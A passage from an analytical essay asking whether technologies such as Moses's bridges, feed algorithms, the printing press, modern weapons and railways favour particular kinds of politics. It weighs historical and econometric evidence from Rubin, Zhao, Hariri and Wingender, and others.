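The grade also depends on the person and the setting. In Laddapong's 2021 interview, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis says the scale should show for whom a technology works and under what circumstances. Davis and Chouinard list three conditions. The first is perception, or what people know about the object. A bus full of high school students crashed into a low bridge on the Southern State Parkway, presumably because the driver didn't know its height. The second is dexterity,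 or skill, since an open road is of little use to somebody who can't drive. The third is cultural and institutional legitimacy. An eight-foot minibus would fit under the arch, but if the law bans buses, its driver still can't use the road. Davis's scheme therefore covers Joerges's point about rights as well as the height of the bridge.

The scale improves on Winner's choice between "requires" and "strongly compatible", but whether the overpass has a political tendency still depends on who owns a car. If, say, 800 of every 1,000 better-off families own a car but only 200 of every 1,000 poor families do, better-off families are four times as likely to be able to use the direct road, even though the overpass lets all cars through. If car ownership later rises to 950 and 900 per 1,000, the two groups have nearly equal access to the road, although the overpass hasn't changed.

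### Bridges that last and algorithms that change

In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, a philosophical reassessment of Winner's essay, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) find even Davis's scale too narrow. They argue that most of Winner's readers look at single objects and their direct effects, and so miss how technologies shape the conditions in which people have a political life at all. They blame this partly on reading the 1980 essay without Winner's later work. In a 1983 essay, Winner argued that telephones, cars and computers go from being tools that people pick up and put down to being part of a way of life that is hard to imagine without them.

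Longo and Coeckelbergh add an idea from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who compared the world of made things to a table that both joins and separates the people around it. Parks, roads and buildings give people something in common to talk and argue about. On this reading, Moses's bridges stopped buses and also helped to make a world in which segregation was part of ordinary life.

The bridges could do this only because they lasted. Longo and Coeckelbergh contrast them with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. TikTok's For You page, for example, adjusts to each user's behaviour, so it changes constantly and differs from one person to the next. Longo and Coeckelbergh therefore think the bridges are a poor model for such systems. They acknowledge that platforms also have lasting parts, such as moderation policies, but say the political effects come more from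 the constant change.

The general claim that technologies shape the conditions of political life can't be tested as they present it. They take from Martin Heidegger a distinction between facts about particular things and the conditions that make those facts possible, and they quote his view that empirical hypotheses can never disclose such conditions. If he is right, no measurement of bridges, news feeds or voters could count against the claim. The claim may still suggest good questions, such as whether people can argue about a news feed that looks different to each of them, but it can't show that a given technology favours one kind of politics over another.

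The claim about algorithms is easier to test. Researchers could open identical new accounts every month and record how often each party's posts appear. If the selection changed every week but one party always got more exposure, the bridge would be a better model than Longo and Coeckelbergh allow. This could easily happen, because a feed that constantly recalibrates may still be adjusting towards a single target the company chose, such as viewing time, just as a thermostat turns the heating on and off all day to hold one set temperature.

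A platform could test whether the constant change matters more than the lasting parts by no longer recalibrating the feed for some randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else. Longo and Coeckelbergh rely on conceptual arguments and other scholars' descriptions of platforms, so this part of their case is a conjecture. Whether it holds also depends on the type of system, since a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is more like a bridge than like TikTok's feed.

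## Did the printing press favour one kind of politics?

The printing press looks like a strong case for the neutrality thesis because, unlike Robert Moses's low bridges, which physically block buses, it has political effects only through what people print and who reads or hears it. Yet many historians think the press helped to break the Catholic Church's monopoly on doctrine in western Europe. If they are right, it had a political tendency that its inventor never intended. Johannes Gutenberg, who developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, wanted to make money, and the Church was among the biggest early customers for print. Some of the earliest surviving sheets from Mainz are indulgences, certificates that promised donors relief from punishment for their sins. Martin Luther's protest against indulgences in 1517 began the Reformation.

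### What movable type changed

A scribe does as much work on the hundredth copy of a book as on the first, but a printer does most of the work before the first copy exists, because someone has to pick out every letter and lock it into a frame. As an invented example, suppose a scribe charges 10 coins for each copy of a pamphlet, while a printer spends 200 coins setting the type and 1 coin per copy. The scribe is cheaper for 20 copies, at 200 coins against 220. For 1,000 copies, the printer spends 1.20 coins per copy, while the scribe still charges 10.

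*Printing and Protestants*, by the economist Jared Rubin (2012), cites historians' estimates that by 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had in the previous thousand years, and that 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Book prices fell by around 85%, though changes in papermaking and oil-based ink also contributed.

Cheap copies made it much harder to silence a dissident. Church officials could hope to track down a few dozen manuscripts, but Luther wrote 30 works that sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so a pamphlet usually spread because printers in other towns reprinted it. Burning one printer's stock left the other printers' copies in circulation. Most people couldn't read, but the pamphlets were only about eight pages long and were written to be read aloud.

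Printing was also easier for rulers to police than copying by hand. A scribe could copy a banned text in a bedroom, but a printer needed a heavy press, metal type and several workers. A strong king could therefore watch every printer in the country. Nobody could do this in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of hundreds of territories covering what is now Germany and its surroundings. The imperial assembly at Worms banned Luther's works in 1521, but it relied on princes and city councils to enforce the ban, and many did not.

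Rubin points out in early drafts that the Church had suppressed earlier critics, such as Jan Hus in Bohemia, who lived before the press. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because although the Church burned Hus in 1415, his followers defeated several crusades and in 1436 won the right to their own form of communion. So a movement could defy Rome without printing, at least in one kingdom. The press better explains how Luther's protest spread to so many places so quickly than why the Church failed to suppress it.

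### Comparing towns with and without a press

Rubin (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure the printing press's effect on the spread of Protestantism. The effect is hard to isolate because printers went where people bought books, often towns with a bishop or a university, where the Church was strong. Without any statistical adjustments, towns that had a press by 1500 were less likely to become Protestant than towns without one.

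Rubin's 2012 draft then adjusts for population, bishops, universities, trade and the distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli worked. After these adjustments, towns with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. The draft finds no clear effect for 1530, which is odd, since the press should have mattered most when Luther's ideas were new.

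Rubin suspected that the adjustments missed factors such as a town's literacy before printing arrived, so he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Towns near Mainz were more likely to get a press because most early printers had been Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and the mixture of metals for casting type was a trade secret. Assuming that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, he found in 2014 that towns with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

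Earlier versions gave quite different figures. Rubin (2011) reported 19 points in a January draft marked as preliminary and 57.4 points in a June draft. The headline figure in the 2012 draft was 52.1 points.

| Draft | Where | Access to printing by 1500 | Protestant by | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | The Empire, with Switzerland and the Netherlands | Press in the town | 1560 | 19 |
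| June 2011 | The Empire, without Switzerland and the Netherlands | Press within 10 miles | 1600 | 57.4 |
| May 2012 | Central and western Europe | Press in the town | 1530 | 52.1 |
| May 2012 | Central and western Europe | Press in the town | 1560 | 43.6 |
| May 2012 | Central and western Europe | Press in the town | 1600 | 28.7 |

Much of the variation arises because the figures measure different things. The three figures from 2012 differ only in the date they cover, and Rubin attributes the decline to the spread of presses to more towns, the growing role of politics, and the Catholic Church's efforts to win back territory. The June 2011 figure is for the same date as the last row, but it covers only the Empire, where most of the religious variation was, and it counts towns that were merely close to a press.

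The result also depends on the statistical model. The January draft used a bivariate probit, which jointly estimates a town's chance of getting a press and its chance of turning Protestant. Rubin tried that model again in 2012 and reports in a footnote that the estimated effect for 1600 was negative, though not distinguishable from zero. This is a real weakness because the published article's main result is for 1600.

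The instrument also raises the estimates a lot, from 11.0 points to 28.7 for 1600. Rubin explains that the plain comparison hides much of the effect because the Church attracted presses and also held back the Reformation. That is plausible, but a faulty instrument could produce the same jump. Even if the instrument is sound, the estimate describes only towns that got a press because they were near Mainz. These were mostly small places, since a city like Cologne would have attracted printers anyway.

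### The trouble with distance

Zhao (2023) argues in *Rethinking “Distance From”* that instruments of this kind are unreliable. By 1480, more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries had presses, so Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have held a town back in 1500.

Distance could nevertheless appear to matter, because neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other. If Protestant towns cluster in one part of the map, distance from almost any fixed point will be correlated with Protestantism. Another economist's regression had found that towns closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant. Zhao showed the problem by rerunning it with 25 other places in Wittenberg's position. For 24 of them, closer towns were also more likely to be Protestant, and the result was statistically significant. The 24 included Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, and Rome,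 the seat of the pope, where nearness is unlikely to have made people Lutheran.

Zhao also simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one random point, then tested whether distance from a different random point appeared to matter. It did in 94% of 100,000 trials.

Zhao ran the replacement test on regressions about Wittenberg, not on Rubin's, and Rubin had taken some precautions. Rubin's regressions include distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich. He also found that distance from Mainz didn't predict other things about a town, such as whether it had a bishop or how fast it was growing. In Zhao's simulations, a false centre stopped mattering once the regression included the true one. But the Reformation probably had many centres, and a regression can't include them all. The obvious check would be to replace Mainz with Rome, Vienna and a couple of dozen other places in Rubin's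 regressions. If most of them produced a similar result, the 29 points would mean very little.

The estimates made without the instrument, at around 10 points, avoid this problem but bring back the one the instrument was meant to solve. The press probably made Protestantism more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

### Princes who watched their neighbours

Whether a town became Protestant often depended on its ruler. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni, 2010) studied 103 territories of the Holy Roman Empire, where princes could make their choice of religion binding on their subjects. Territories were less likely to turn Protestant if they were larger, ruled by a bishop or other churchman, or further from Wittenberg.

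Cantoni does not think the slow spread of Luther's ideas explains why distance from Wittenberg mattered. In a later draft of *Adopting a new religion*, he counts 201 editions of Luther's books printed in Augsburg by 1526 and 191 in Wittenberg, about 410 kilometres away. Towns far from Wittenberg also got their first Protestant preacher about as early as towns nearby. In the same draft, Cantoni analysed 249 towns, and the effect of having a press disappeared once the regression included all the other factors.

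Cantoni's explanation is military. A prince who broke with Rome risked an attack by the emperor, Charles V, who in 1543 induced the Duchy of Jülich-Kleve-Berg to give up its plans to convert. The risk was smaller if neighbouring states had already converted and might help. Saxony, where Luther lived, was the first large state to commit itself, so Protestantism spread outwards from there.

Zhao reran this regression, so the criticism of distance applies to Cantoni at least as much as to Rubin. Zhao adds that the territory of Luther's Saxony was intertwined with that of a second Saxony, a Catholic military power. Its presence would have cancelled much of the protection that Luther's Saxony offered.

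*The Role of Neighbourhood Relations in Confessionalisation* tracks when each territory converted and how many of its neighbours had recently done so, so its test doesn't rely on distance from any particular town. Recent conversions among neighbours explained a territory's conversion better than any other factor, and the effect was strongest for weak territories. Fear of attack fits this pattern better than imitation does, because it is unclear why rulers of weak territories would have copied their neighbours more.

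These findings suggest a smaller role for the press, but they don't contradict Rubin's main idea. Cheap pamphlets may have created demand for reform almost everywhere, and the balance of power may then have decided where reform succeeded. Cologne, one of the Empire's biggest printing centres, stayed Catholic. Rubin's instrumental estimates shrink from 52.1 points in 1530 to 28.7 in 1600, which would fit this account well, but the estimates without the instrument show no such decline.

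### One printer or several

Presses had been running for more than 60 years when Luther protested, and for most of that time they had printed what the Church wanted. It is therefore unclear whether printing's political effects came from the machine or from the market around it.

Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, find that competition between a city's printers predicts what they printed, and that Protestant printing was associated with changes in a city's institutions. A hypothetical town illustrates why competition would affect what gets printed. If the town's only printer lives on orders from the bishop, printing Luther would be foolish. A second printer who can't win the bishop's business has much less to lose.

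Competition might itself result from a town's open-mindedness, so Dittmar and Seabold checked their findings using the deaths of printers. *New media, competition and growth* (Dittmar, 2015) describes the data, which cover more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner died early, the firm's output collapsed, which changed how much competition the city's other printers faced. A printer's age at death has little to do with the town's theology, so these deaths are a better source of chance variation than distance. Plague is a possible exception, since it killed printers and may also have changed people's religious views.

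The press seems to have made mass copying cheap, while competition affected whose words got copied. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) summarises Dittmar and Seabold as holding that competition was everything to the Gutenberg revolution, but that goes too far. Zhao cites an estimate of ten million pamphlets for 1518 to 1530, which no number of competing scribes could have produced.

Research on the language of print supports this reading. In the decade before the Reformation, only a third of printed works were in everyday languages such as German, and most of the rest were in Latin, which few people could read. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) compares printing towns that became Protestant with those that stayed Catholic. In the first decade after 1517, religious printing in everyday languages rose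 by 50% more in the Protestant towns, while Latin printing showed no such difference. Catholic towns near a Protestant one also switched to everyday languages faster than those farther away. Binzel and colleagues conclude that religious competition weakened the Church's influence over the language of print. The presses were much the same before and after 1517, so they can't explain the change.

### Licences, lists and the king's newspaper

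The simplest way for rulers to control the market for print was to grant printers privileges that could be withdrawn. A privilege gave one printer the exclusive right to publish a title, often for several years, so printers who held valuable privileges had good reason not to annoy the ruler. In England, the crown chartered the Stationers' Company in 1557 and let it search for illegal presses, which gave established printers an official role in suppressing their unlicensed competitors. A decree of 1586 confined printing almost entirely to London, with one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. English licensing before publication lasted, with interruptions, until 1695, when Parliament let the law lapse.

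The Catholic Church issued its first general Index of Forbidden Books in 1559 and a revised one in 1564, and Catholics who read the listed works risked punishment. The Index worked best where local rulers and bishops enforced it, as they did in much of Italy. In Protestant countries it could even draw attention to the books it banned. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used it as a guide to books worth acquiring.

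Governments also became publishers. Emperor Maximilian used the press to rally support for his policies even before the Reformation. In 1631 Théophraste Renaudot founded a weekly newspaper, the *Gazette*, with the backing of Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of France. It had a monopoly on printing political news, and Louis XIII wrote some of its reports himself. Renaudot could leave out whatever embarrassed the king, so he had little need to lie. Twentieth-century parties with their own newspapers took such omissions much further.

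These controls were incomplete, since readers in Paris could get French-language newspapers from the Dutch Republic, where the French king had no authority over printers. But the controls show that the press could serve a ruler well as long as the ruler decided who could own one. Richelieu's France is much closer to the group of states in the invented 100-state example where the ruler controls the medium.

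### The witch-hunter's manual

Printing could also spread persecution without much help from central authorities. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had long believed in witches, but large-scale hunts were new. In the fifteenth century some theologians began to argue that witches belonged to a conspiracy with the devil, and in 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published a manual based on that idea, the *Malleus maleficarum* ("Hammer of Evil-Doers"). It urged town magistrates to prosecute witches themselves and to allow torture and hearsay, which courts normally restricted. Printers issued 28 editions, when most books of the period had only one.

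Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, followed 553 cities to see when, if ever, each held its first witch trial. Only about a quarter held any. When the number of editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum* published in the previous ten years rose from about one to about three, the odds that a city would start holding trials rose by roughly 30%. Cities were also more likely to start if others nearby had recently done so.

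The evidence for the book's influence is weaker than the evidence for the influence of neighbouring cities. Doten-Snitker and colleagues expected cities close to a place of publication to be more affected, but found no such pattern. They explain this by saying that books travel easily, which is reasonable. But the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the result for the book compares periods rather than places. Anything else that made people more afraid of witches in the same decades could have produced it.

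Printers might also have reissued the *Malleus* because hunts were already creating demand for it. But only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. Purely local demand is therefore unlikely, though printers could have been selling to hunters elsewhere. There is also direct evidence of the book's influence from Nuremberg, where the council consulted it in 1489 when considering charges against residents, and from Trier, where the authorities cited it in the early 1580s to justify trials.

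Free and imperial cities, which largely governed themselves, had nearly six times the odds of starting trials, other things being equal. These cities were also unusually open to the Reformation, which 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted at least for a time. Local independence let in new ideas, including some lethal ones. But this wasn't a general rule, since self-governing merchant cities in the Hanseatic League had much lower odds of holding trials.

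### Where print came late, or early

All of this evidence concerns one region, and printing had a different history elsewhere. In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish printers in Istanbul were publishing in Hebrew by about 1500, but the first Muslim-run press to print Turkish in Arabic script did not publish a book until 1729. Its founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, had the sultan's permission to print dictionaries, histories and scientific works, but not the Quran or books on Islamic law.

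Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in 2012 that the Ottoman Empire was slow to adopt the printing press for political reasons. On their account, the sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and the scholars' authority depended on controlling how knowledge was passed on. Mass printing would have undermined the scholars, so the sultans restricted it until they had other sources of legitimacy. Guns posed no such threat to the scholars, and the sultans adopted them quickly.

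The usual account of why printing came late to the Ottoman Empire includes decrees by Bayezid II in 1485 and Selim I in 1515 that banned it on pain of death. In 2017 the historian Kathryn Schwartz questioned whether these bans ever existed. She found that the evidence for them was very thin and that later scholars had largely relied on claims by European writers. An order of 1588 protected European merchants who sold printed books in Arabic. Other explanations for the delay are that scribes already met much of the demand and that the joined letters of Arabic script require hundreds of different pieces of type. After Müteferrika died, his press stood almost idle for decades, though the sultan had already permitted printing.

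The disagreement matters because a ban would show that rulers expected the press to weaken them. Without a ban, the late start may show mainly that few people wanted printed books. Neither explanation would show what effect the press would have had in Istanbul in 1520.

East Asia had printing long before Europe. Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by the eighth century, and in the tenth the government used them to publish the Confucian classics. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, but because Chinese has thousands of characters, carving a page usually cost less than sorting type. Woodblock printing needs no foundry or heavy press, and a carver can work almost anywhere. If cheap copying alone weakened central authority, it would probably have done so in China.

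In imperial China, commercial publishers sold novels and satire, and religious sects printed their own scriptures. But the state examinations, which led to government posts, created an enormous market for orthodox books, and because the empire was unified, officials could pursue a banned text across provincial borders. In the late eighteenth century, the Qianlong emperor's officials destroyed around 3,000 titles. Dynasties changed, but printing did not end the official status of Confucian doctrine.

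Korea is the closest parallel to Mainz, because Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377. King Taejong set up a royal type foundry in 1403, and for centuries the court controlled most of the metal type and used it to print small runs for officials and scholars. Because the king was the main owner, nobody had much reason to print what he disliked. This fits Dittmar and Seabold's view of competition, but Korea and the Empire differed in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

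### Protestant does not mean democratic

Rubin and Cantoni both measure which church a place belonged to, which is a poor guide to how free its people were. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let princes choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for everyone in their territory. Lutheran princes also took over powers that had belonged to bishops. Denmark became Lutheran in 1536 and an absolute monarchy in 1660. Venice stayed a Catholic republic and had one of the largest printing industries in Europe.

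The German peasants who rebelled in 1524 and 1525 came closer to making democratic demands. Their Twelve Articles called for communities to choose their own pastors and for an end to serfdom, and printers issued more than twenty editions within months. The princes crushed the revolt, and Luther, who owed much of his fame to the press, urged them on. Printing spread the demands across southern Germany but did not give the peasants the military force to win them.

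Requirement is the easiest of the four senses of "political" to reject, since Dutch republicans, French cardinals and Korean kings all ran presses. The press also had no political purpose, because Gutenberg and most of his successors were running businesses. Any slant came from what people printed, and the same workshop could produce an indulgence one year and an attack on indulgences the next.

The evidence that the press had a political tendency is moderately good, as long as the claim is narrow. The press made it harder for one institution to keep a monopoly on doctrine where many printers competed and no single ruler could shut them all down. When one ruler controlled the printers, it mostly strengthened whatever doctrine that ruler preferred. Breaking a monopoly on doctrine did not make people more tolerant, since both Protestant and Catholic magistrates took up the theory of witchcraft.

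Printing might still have favoured democracy much later. Binzel and colleagues suggest that the shift to everyday languages gradually let less privileged people take part in public life, which led to more inclusive institutions. But this would have taken centuries, and too much else changed in that time for a comparison of towns in 1600 to confirm it.

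## Do cheap weapons favour democracy and costly ones despotism?

Kings could keep watch on printers partly because a press was heavy and expensive. George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay from October 1945. He suggested that ages in which the dominant weapon is costly or hard to make tend to be despotic, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical weapons", and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic" ones.

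Orwell's reasoning depends on who can make, buy and use the dominant weapon. Workshops almost anywhere could produce a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought this helped the American and French revolutions succeed. The breech-loading rifle was harder to make, but scores of countries could make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and economical with ammunition. Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Orwell believed that every later development favoured the state. By his count, five countries could fight a large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state, though it might also have ended civilisation. Since only three or four countries could afford to build one, he expected the bomb to make revolt more hopeless.

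The price of weapons could affect the balance of power between a government and rebels, even though the government is nearly always richer. Suppose a government has 1,000,000 coins and 5,000 soldiers it can trust, while the rebels have 200,000 coins and 20,000 volunteers. If the best weapon is a rifle that costs 10 coins, both sides can arm everyone, and the rebels have four times as many armed fighters. If the best weapon is a tank that costs 50,000 coins, the government can buy 20 and the rebels only 4. As weapons become more expensive, the limit on each side shifts from the number of people willing to fight to the amount of money it has.

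Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A machine gun, for example, is an answer to a crowd with rifles. Once the ruler has machine guns, the rifle is no longer the dominant weapon, although it is as cheap as ever. This proviso makes the rule more plausible but harder to refute, because whenever armed people lose, a defender of the rule can say that the government had an answer. A fair test would require identifying the dominant weapon beforehand. Although Orwell used the word "inherently", he was claiming only a tendency and had no doubt that people could find exceptions.

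### Twenty-nine weapons

The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender have come closest to testing the rule. For *Jumping the Gun* (2023), they recorded when each independent state adopted each of 29 weapons between 1820 and 2010, in six categories: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. At the start of the period, a skilled soldier with a flintlock could fire two or three shots a minute and hit someone at most 75 metres away, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). During the Arab Spring, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters.

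In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender score each country by the number of these weapons it has adopted. They find that, among autocracies with similar incomes, those above the median score were half as likely to become democracies as those below it. But a ruler who is strong for other reasons, such as oil money or a loyal army, may also buy more weapons. In that case, the weapons would be correlated with his survival but would not cause it.

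To separate cause from effect, Hariri and Wingender used an instrumental variable based on geography. Weapons tend to spread between nearby countries, so the researchers predicted each country's arms from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to closer ones. In a simplified version with only two other countries, suppose one is 500 kilometres away and has tanks, while the other is 2,000 kilometres away and has none. The nearer one counts four times as much, so the predicted score for tanks is 0.8 out of 1. A dictator can't choose what other governments buy, so this score shouldn't reflect his own strength.

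By this method, autocracies with the most advanced arms had a yearly chance of becoming democratic about 1.3 percentage points lower than those with the least advanced. Democratisation is rare, so this is a large effect. If the yearly chance were, say, 2.5% with old weapons and 1.2% with new ones, about 40 of every 100 autocracies with old weapons would become democracies within 20 years, compared with about 21 of every 100 with new ones.

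The effect seems to come largely from what happens during revolts. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) compares autocracies in the years around the start of a resistance movement. The movement raised the chance of democratisation a year later by 15 percentage points where the government's weapons were less advanced than the median, but made little or no difference where they were more advanced. Advanced weapons also made every other kind of regime change less likely, except military coups, which makes sense because soldiers planning a coup have the weapons themselves.

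### How far does this support Orwell?

The result depends on the assumption that the weapons of nearby countries affect a country's politics only through its own weapons. This could easily be false. A neighbour that buys tanks may start a war, and revolutions also spread between neighbours, as they did in 1848 and 1989. Hariri and Wingender's instrument is better than distance from Mainz because it changes from year to year as weapons spread, but neighbouring countries still resemble one another, as neighbouring towns do.

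Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis. The main result held when they left out any single country, decade or region, and when they gave less weight to weapons a country had owned for a long time. They were less sure about the instrument, which Hariri and Wingender had reported was unrelated to a country's income, trade, wars between states and military disputes. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random 1,000 times. The shuffled version was as closely related to these factors as the real one 21 times for wars, once for income, and never for trade or military disputes. So the real instrument appears to be related to all four, which Hariri and Wingender needed to rule out.

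The shuffling test is probably a poor check on the instrument. Sen and colleagues shuffled the finished scores because recalculating them from reshuffled data would have taken about ten days. Real scores drift slowly over the years, as incomes and trade do, and two things that drift slowly often look related by chance. Shuffling removes that drift, so shuffled scores rarely look related to them by chance. The instrument may still be sound, but this test doesn't settle the question.

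Even a perfect instrument would not make this a direct test of Orwell's rule, because Hariri and Wingender measure how advanced a government's weapons are, not how much they cost. An advanced weapon can still be fairly cheap. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports that an assault rifle costs the American government only about 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century. Orwell would presumably have counted assault rifles as democratic weapons, but in these data they raise the dictator's score for military technology.

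Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell with approval, but their explanation differs somewhat from his. Tanks and aircraft cost far more each than muskets, but they do more damage per dollar and per soldier, so a small loyal force can hold off a large crowd. Suppose a ruler once needed 500 musketeers to clear a square and now needs 10 men with machine guns. He can pay those 10 well and choose them from his own region or family. Protesters may be unable to afford modern weapons, but on this account the weapons help the ruler because they make repression cheap.

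The data also don't include weapons in private hands, so they can't show whether giving rifles to ordinary people would have helped them. They don't show how many tanks a government had or whether its soldiers would fire, either. In June 1989, the Chinese army cleared the protesters around Tiananmen Square with tanks and rifles. That October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces, who were also well armed, let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Because Hariri and Wingender follow autocracies to see which became democratic, their main result doesn't show whether advanced weapons turn democracies into dictatorships. Sweden and Norway have modern fighter jets, and these don't seem to endanger their democracies.

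### Why Western Europe was different

Western Europeans invented many of these weapons and had them early, yet democracy took hold there. Hariri and Wingender argue that this happened because weapons and the rest of the economy developed together. The arms makers Krupp and Vickers began as steelmakers, and Henry Bessemer developed his process for making cheap steel because he wanted stronger artillery. The same industrial growth that gave rulers better guns also produced a middle class that wanted the vote, so the balance of power didn't shift dramatically.

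In most other places the weapons came first, because governments could import steel cannon without building a steel industry, and generally did. In 2010, the poorest countries had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, but on average as many military technologies as rich countries had in the 1960s. Hariri and Wingender call this a "coercive imbalance". In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on the Journal of Politics blog, they write that it let rulers entrench themselves while demand for political reform was still limited. By the time a middle class emerged, its opponents already had tanks and aircraft.

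This part of their argument is close to Orwell's. They note that participatory institutions spread in Western Europe when cheap small arms were replacing cavalry, which most people could not afford. The argument explains the difference between Western Europe and other regions better than it explains differences within Western Europe. Britain and Germany both had heavy industry, modern weapons and a large middle class in 1930, but only Germany was a dictatorship by the end of 1933.

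### Railways and the mass army

Weapons may also have affected political rights through the size of armies. Musketeers needed little training but were effective mainly when firing together in large groups, so rulers needed many men, and many officials to tax and recruit them. On this account, ordinary people gained rights because the state needed them as soldiers, whether or not they could have overthrown it. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012; published as an article in 2014) accepts that army size matters for politics but argues that railways, more than guns, produced the mass army.

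They argue that food limited the size of armies. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the land they marched through. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. An army of millions living this way would have run out of food almost at once. Trains could bring bread and shells every day, and the telegraph allowed generals to command forces spread over hundreds of kilometres.

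Onorato and colleagues collected figures for thirteen great powers, the states that played a major part in international security, between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which a great power was at war:

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

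They then looked for sudden changes at three dates. The French Revolution began in 1789, and many scholars think it made mass armies possible by inventing the idea of the nation in arms. In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. By 1970 cruise missiles were practical, so a country could destroy distant targets without sending an army. Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found that wartime forces were about two million men larger after 1859 and more than a million smaller after 1970. They found no clear change after 1789. Revolutionary France ordered mass conscription in 1793 but soon gave it up, and Napoleon let wealthy men pay someone else to serve in their place.

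Many other things changed in the decades after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also added the length of each country's railways to the analysis. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, and most of the increase after 1859 disappeared, as expected if railways explain it. Governments that wanted large armies might also have built more track, which would make railways look more important than they were. The researchers reply that governments expecting war usually took over existing lines and rarely built more. A bigger problem is that the estimates depend a good deal on the two world wars. Leaving out the First World War alone makes no difference, but leaving out both does.

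Large armies do not automatically bring political rights, but they can give a ruler a reason to grant them. A ruler who needs a soldier from almost every family depends on people's willingness to serve. Unwilling recruits hide, desert or fight badly, and catching them takes officials and police, so offering them the vote may be easier. As early as the fifth century BC, an anonymous Athenian author, whom Onorato and colleagues cite, thought it fair that the poor had so much power in Athens because they rowed its warships. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun", and in 1909 parliament gave most men the vote.

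Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a larger share of their population than other great powers did, by about 1.3 percentage points. This fits the idea of a bargain but doesn't establish it, because their analysis treats democracy as a cause of mobilisation, not a result of it. A bargain can also produce something other than democracy. In the 1940s, the Chinese Communists won over peasant soldiers with land reform and never held free elections. Sometimes the bargain came very late or not at all. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, but the tsar didn't allow an elected parliament until 1906. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union conscripted millions of men and gave them no say in government.

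Railways are a hard case for Orwell's rule. They are expensive, and a government can use them to rush loyal troops to a rebellious city, so the rule implies that they favour despotism. The mass-army account implies that they favour political rights, because they make the state dependent on millions of soldiers. Both effects may be real, and which is stronger probably depends on whether a ruler is more afraid of other states or of his own subjects. Both accounts imply that tanks, aircraft and missiles favour despotism, because these weapons weaken rebels and reduce the number of soldiers a state needs.

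### Guns for slaves

The flintlock musket is Orwell's best example of a democratic weapon, but in the eighteenth century European traders exchanged large numbers of flintlocks for enslaved people in West Africa. In the early 1680s, Britain's Royal African Company sent about 2,600 firearms a year. The historian Joseph Inikori estimates that by the end of the eighteenth century the British were sending between 150,000 and 200,000 a year.

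Historians disagree about whether the guns caused the enslavement. Some think they made it easier to capture people and march them to the coast. Others, such as Philip Curtin, argue that African rulers wanted guns for wars they would have fought anyway, and sold the prisoners afterwards. Osei Bonsu, king of Asante in what is now Ghana, insisted that he did not make war "to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief". People also used muskets to hunt elephants and defend walled towns against raiders.

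In *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, Whatley (2017) tried to settle the question with annual figures for British gunpowder exports to Africa and British slave purchases between 1699 and 1807. Whatley used gunpowder because, unlike guns, it varies little in quality. After estimating the normal long-run relationship between gunpowder exports and slave purchases, Whatley found that British traders bought more slaves in the year after gunpowder exports were higher than normal. If the powder had only been a form of payment, purchases would have risen in the same year. A year's delay would have given the Africans who bought the powder time to use it.

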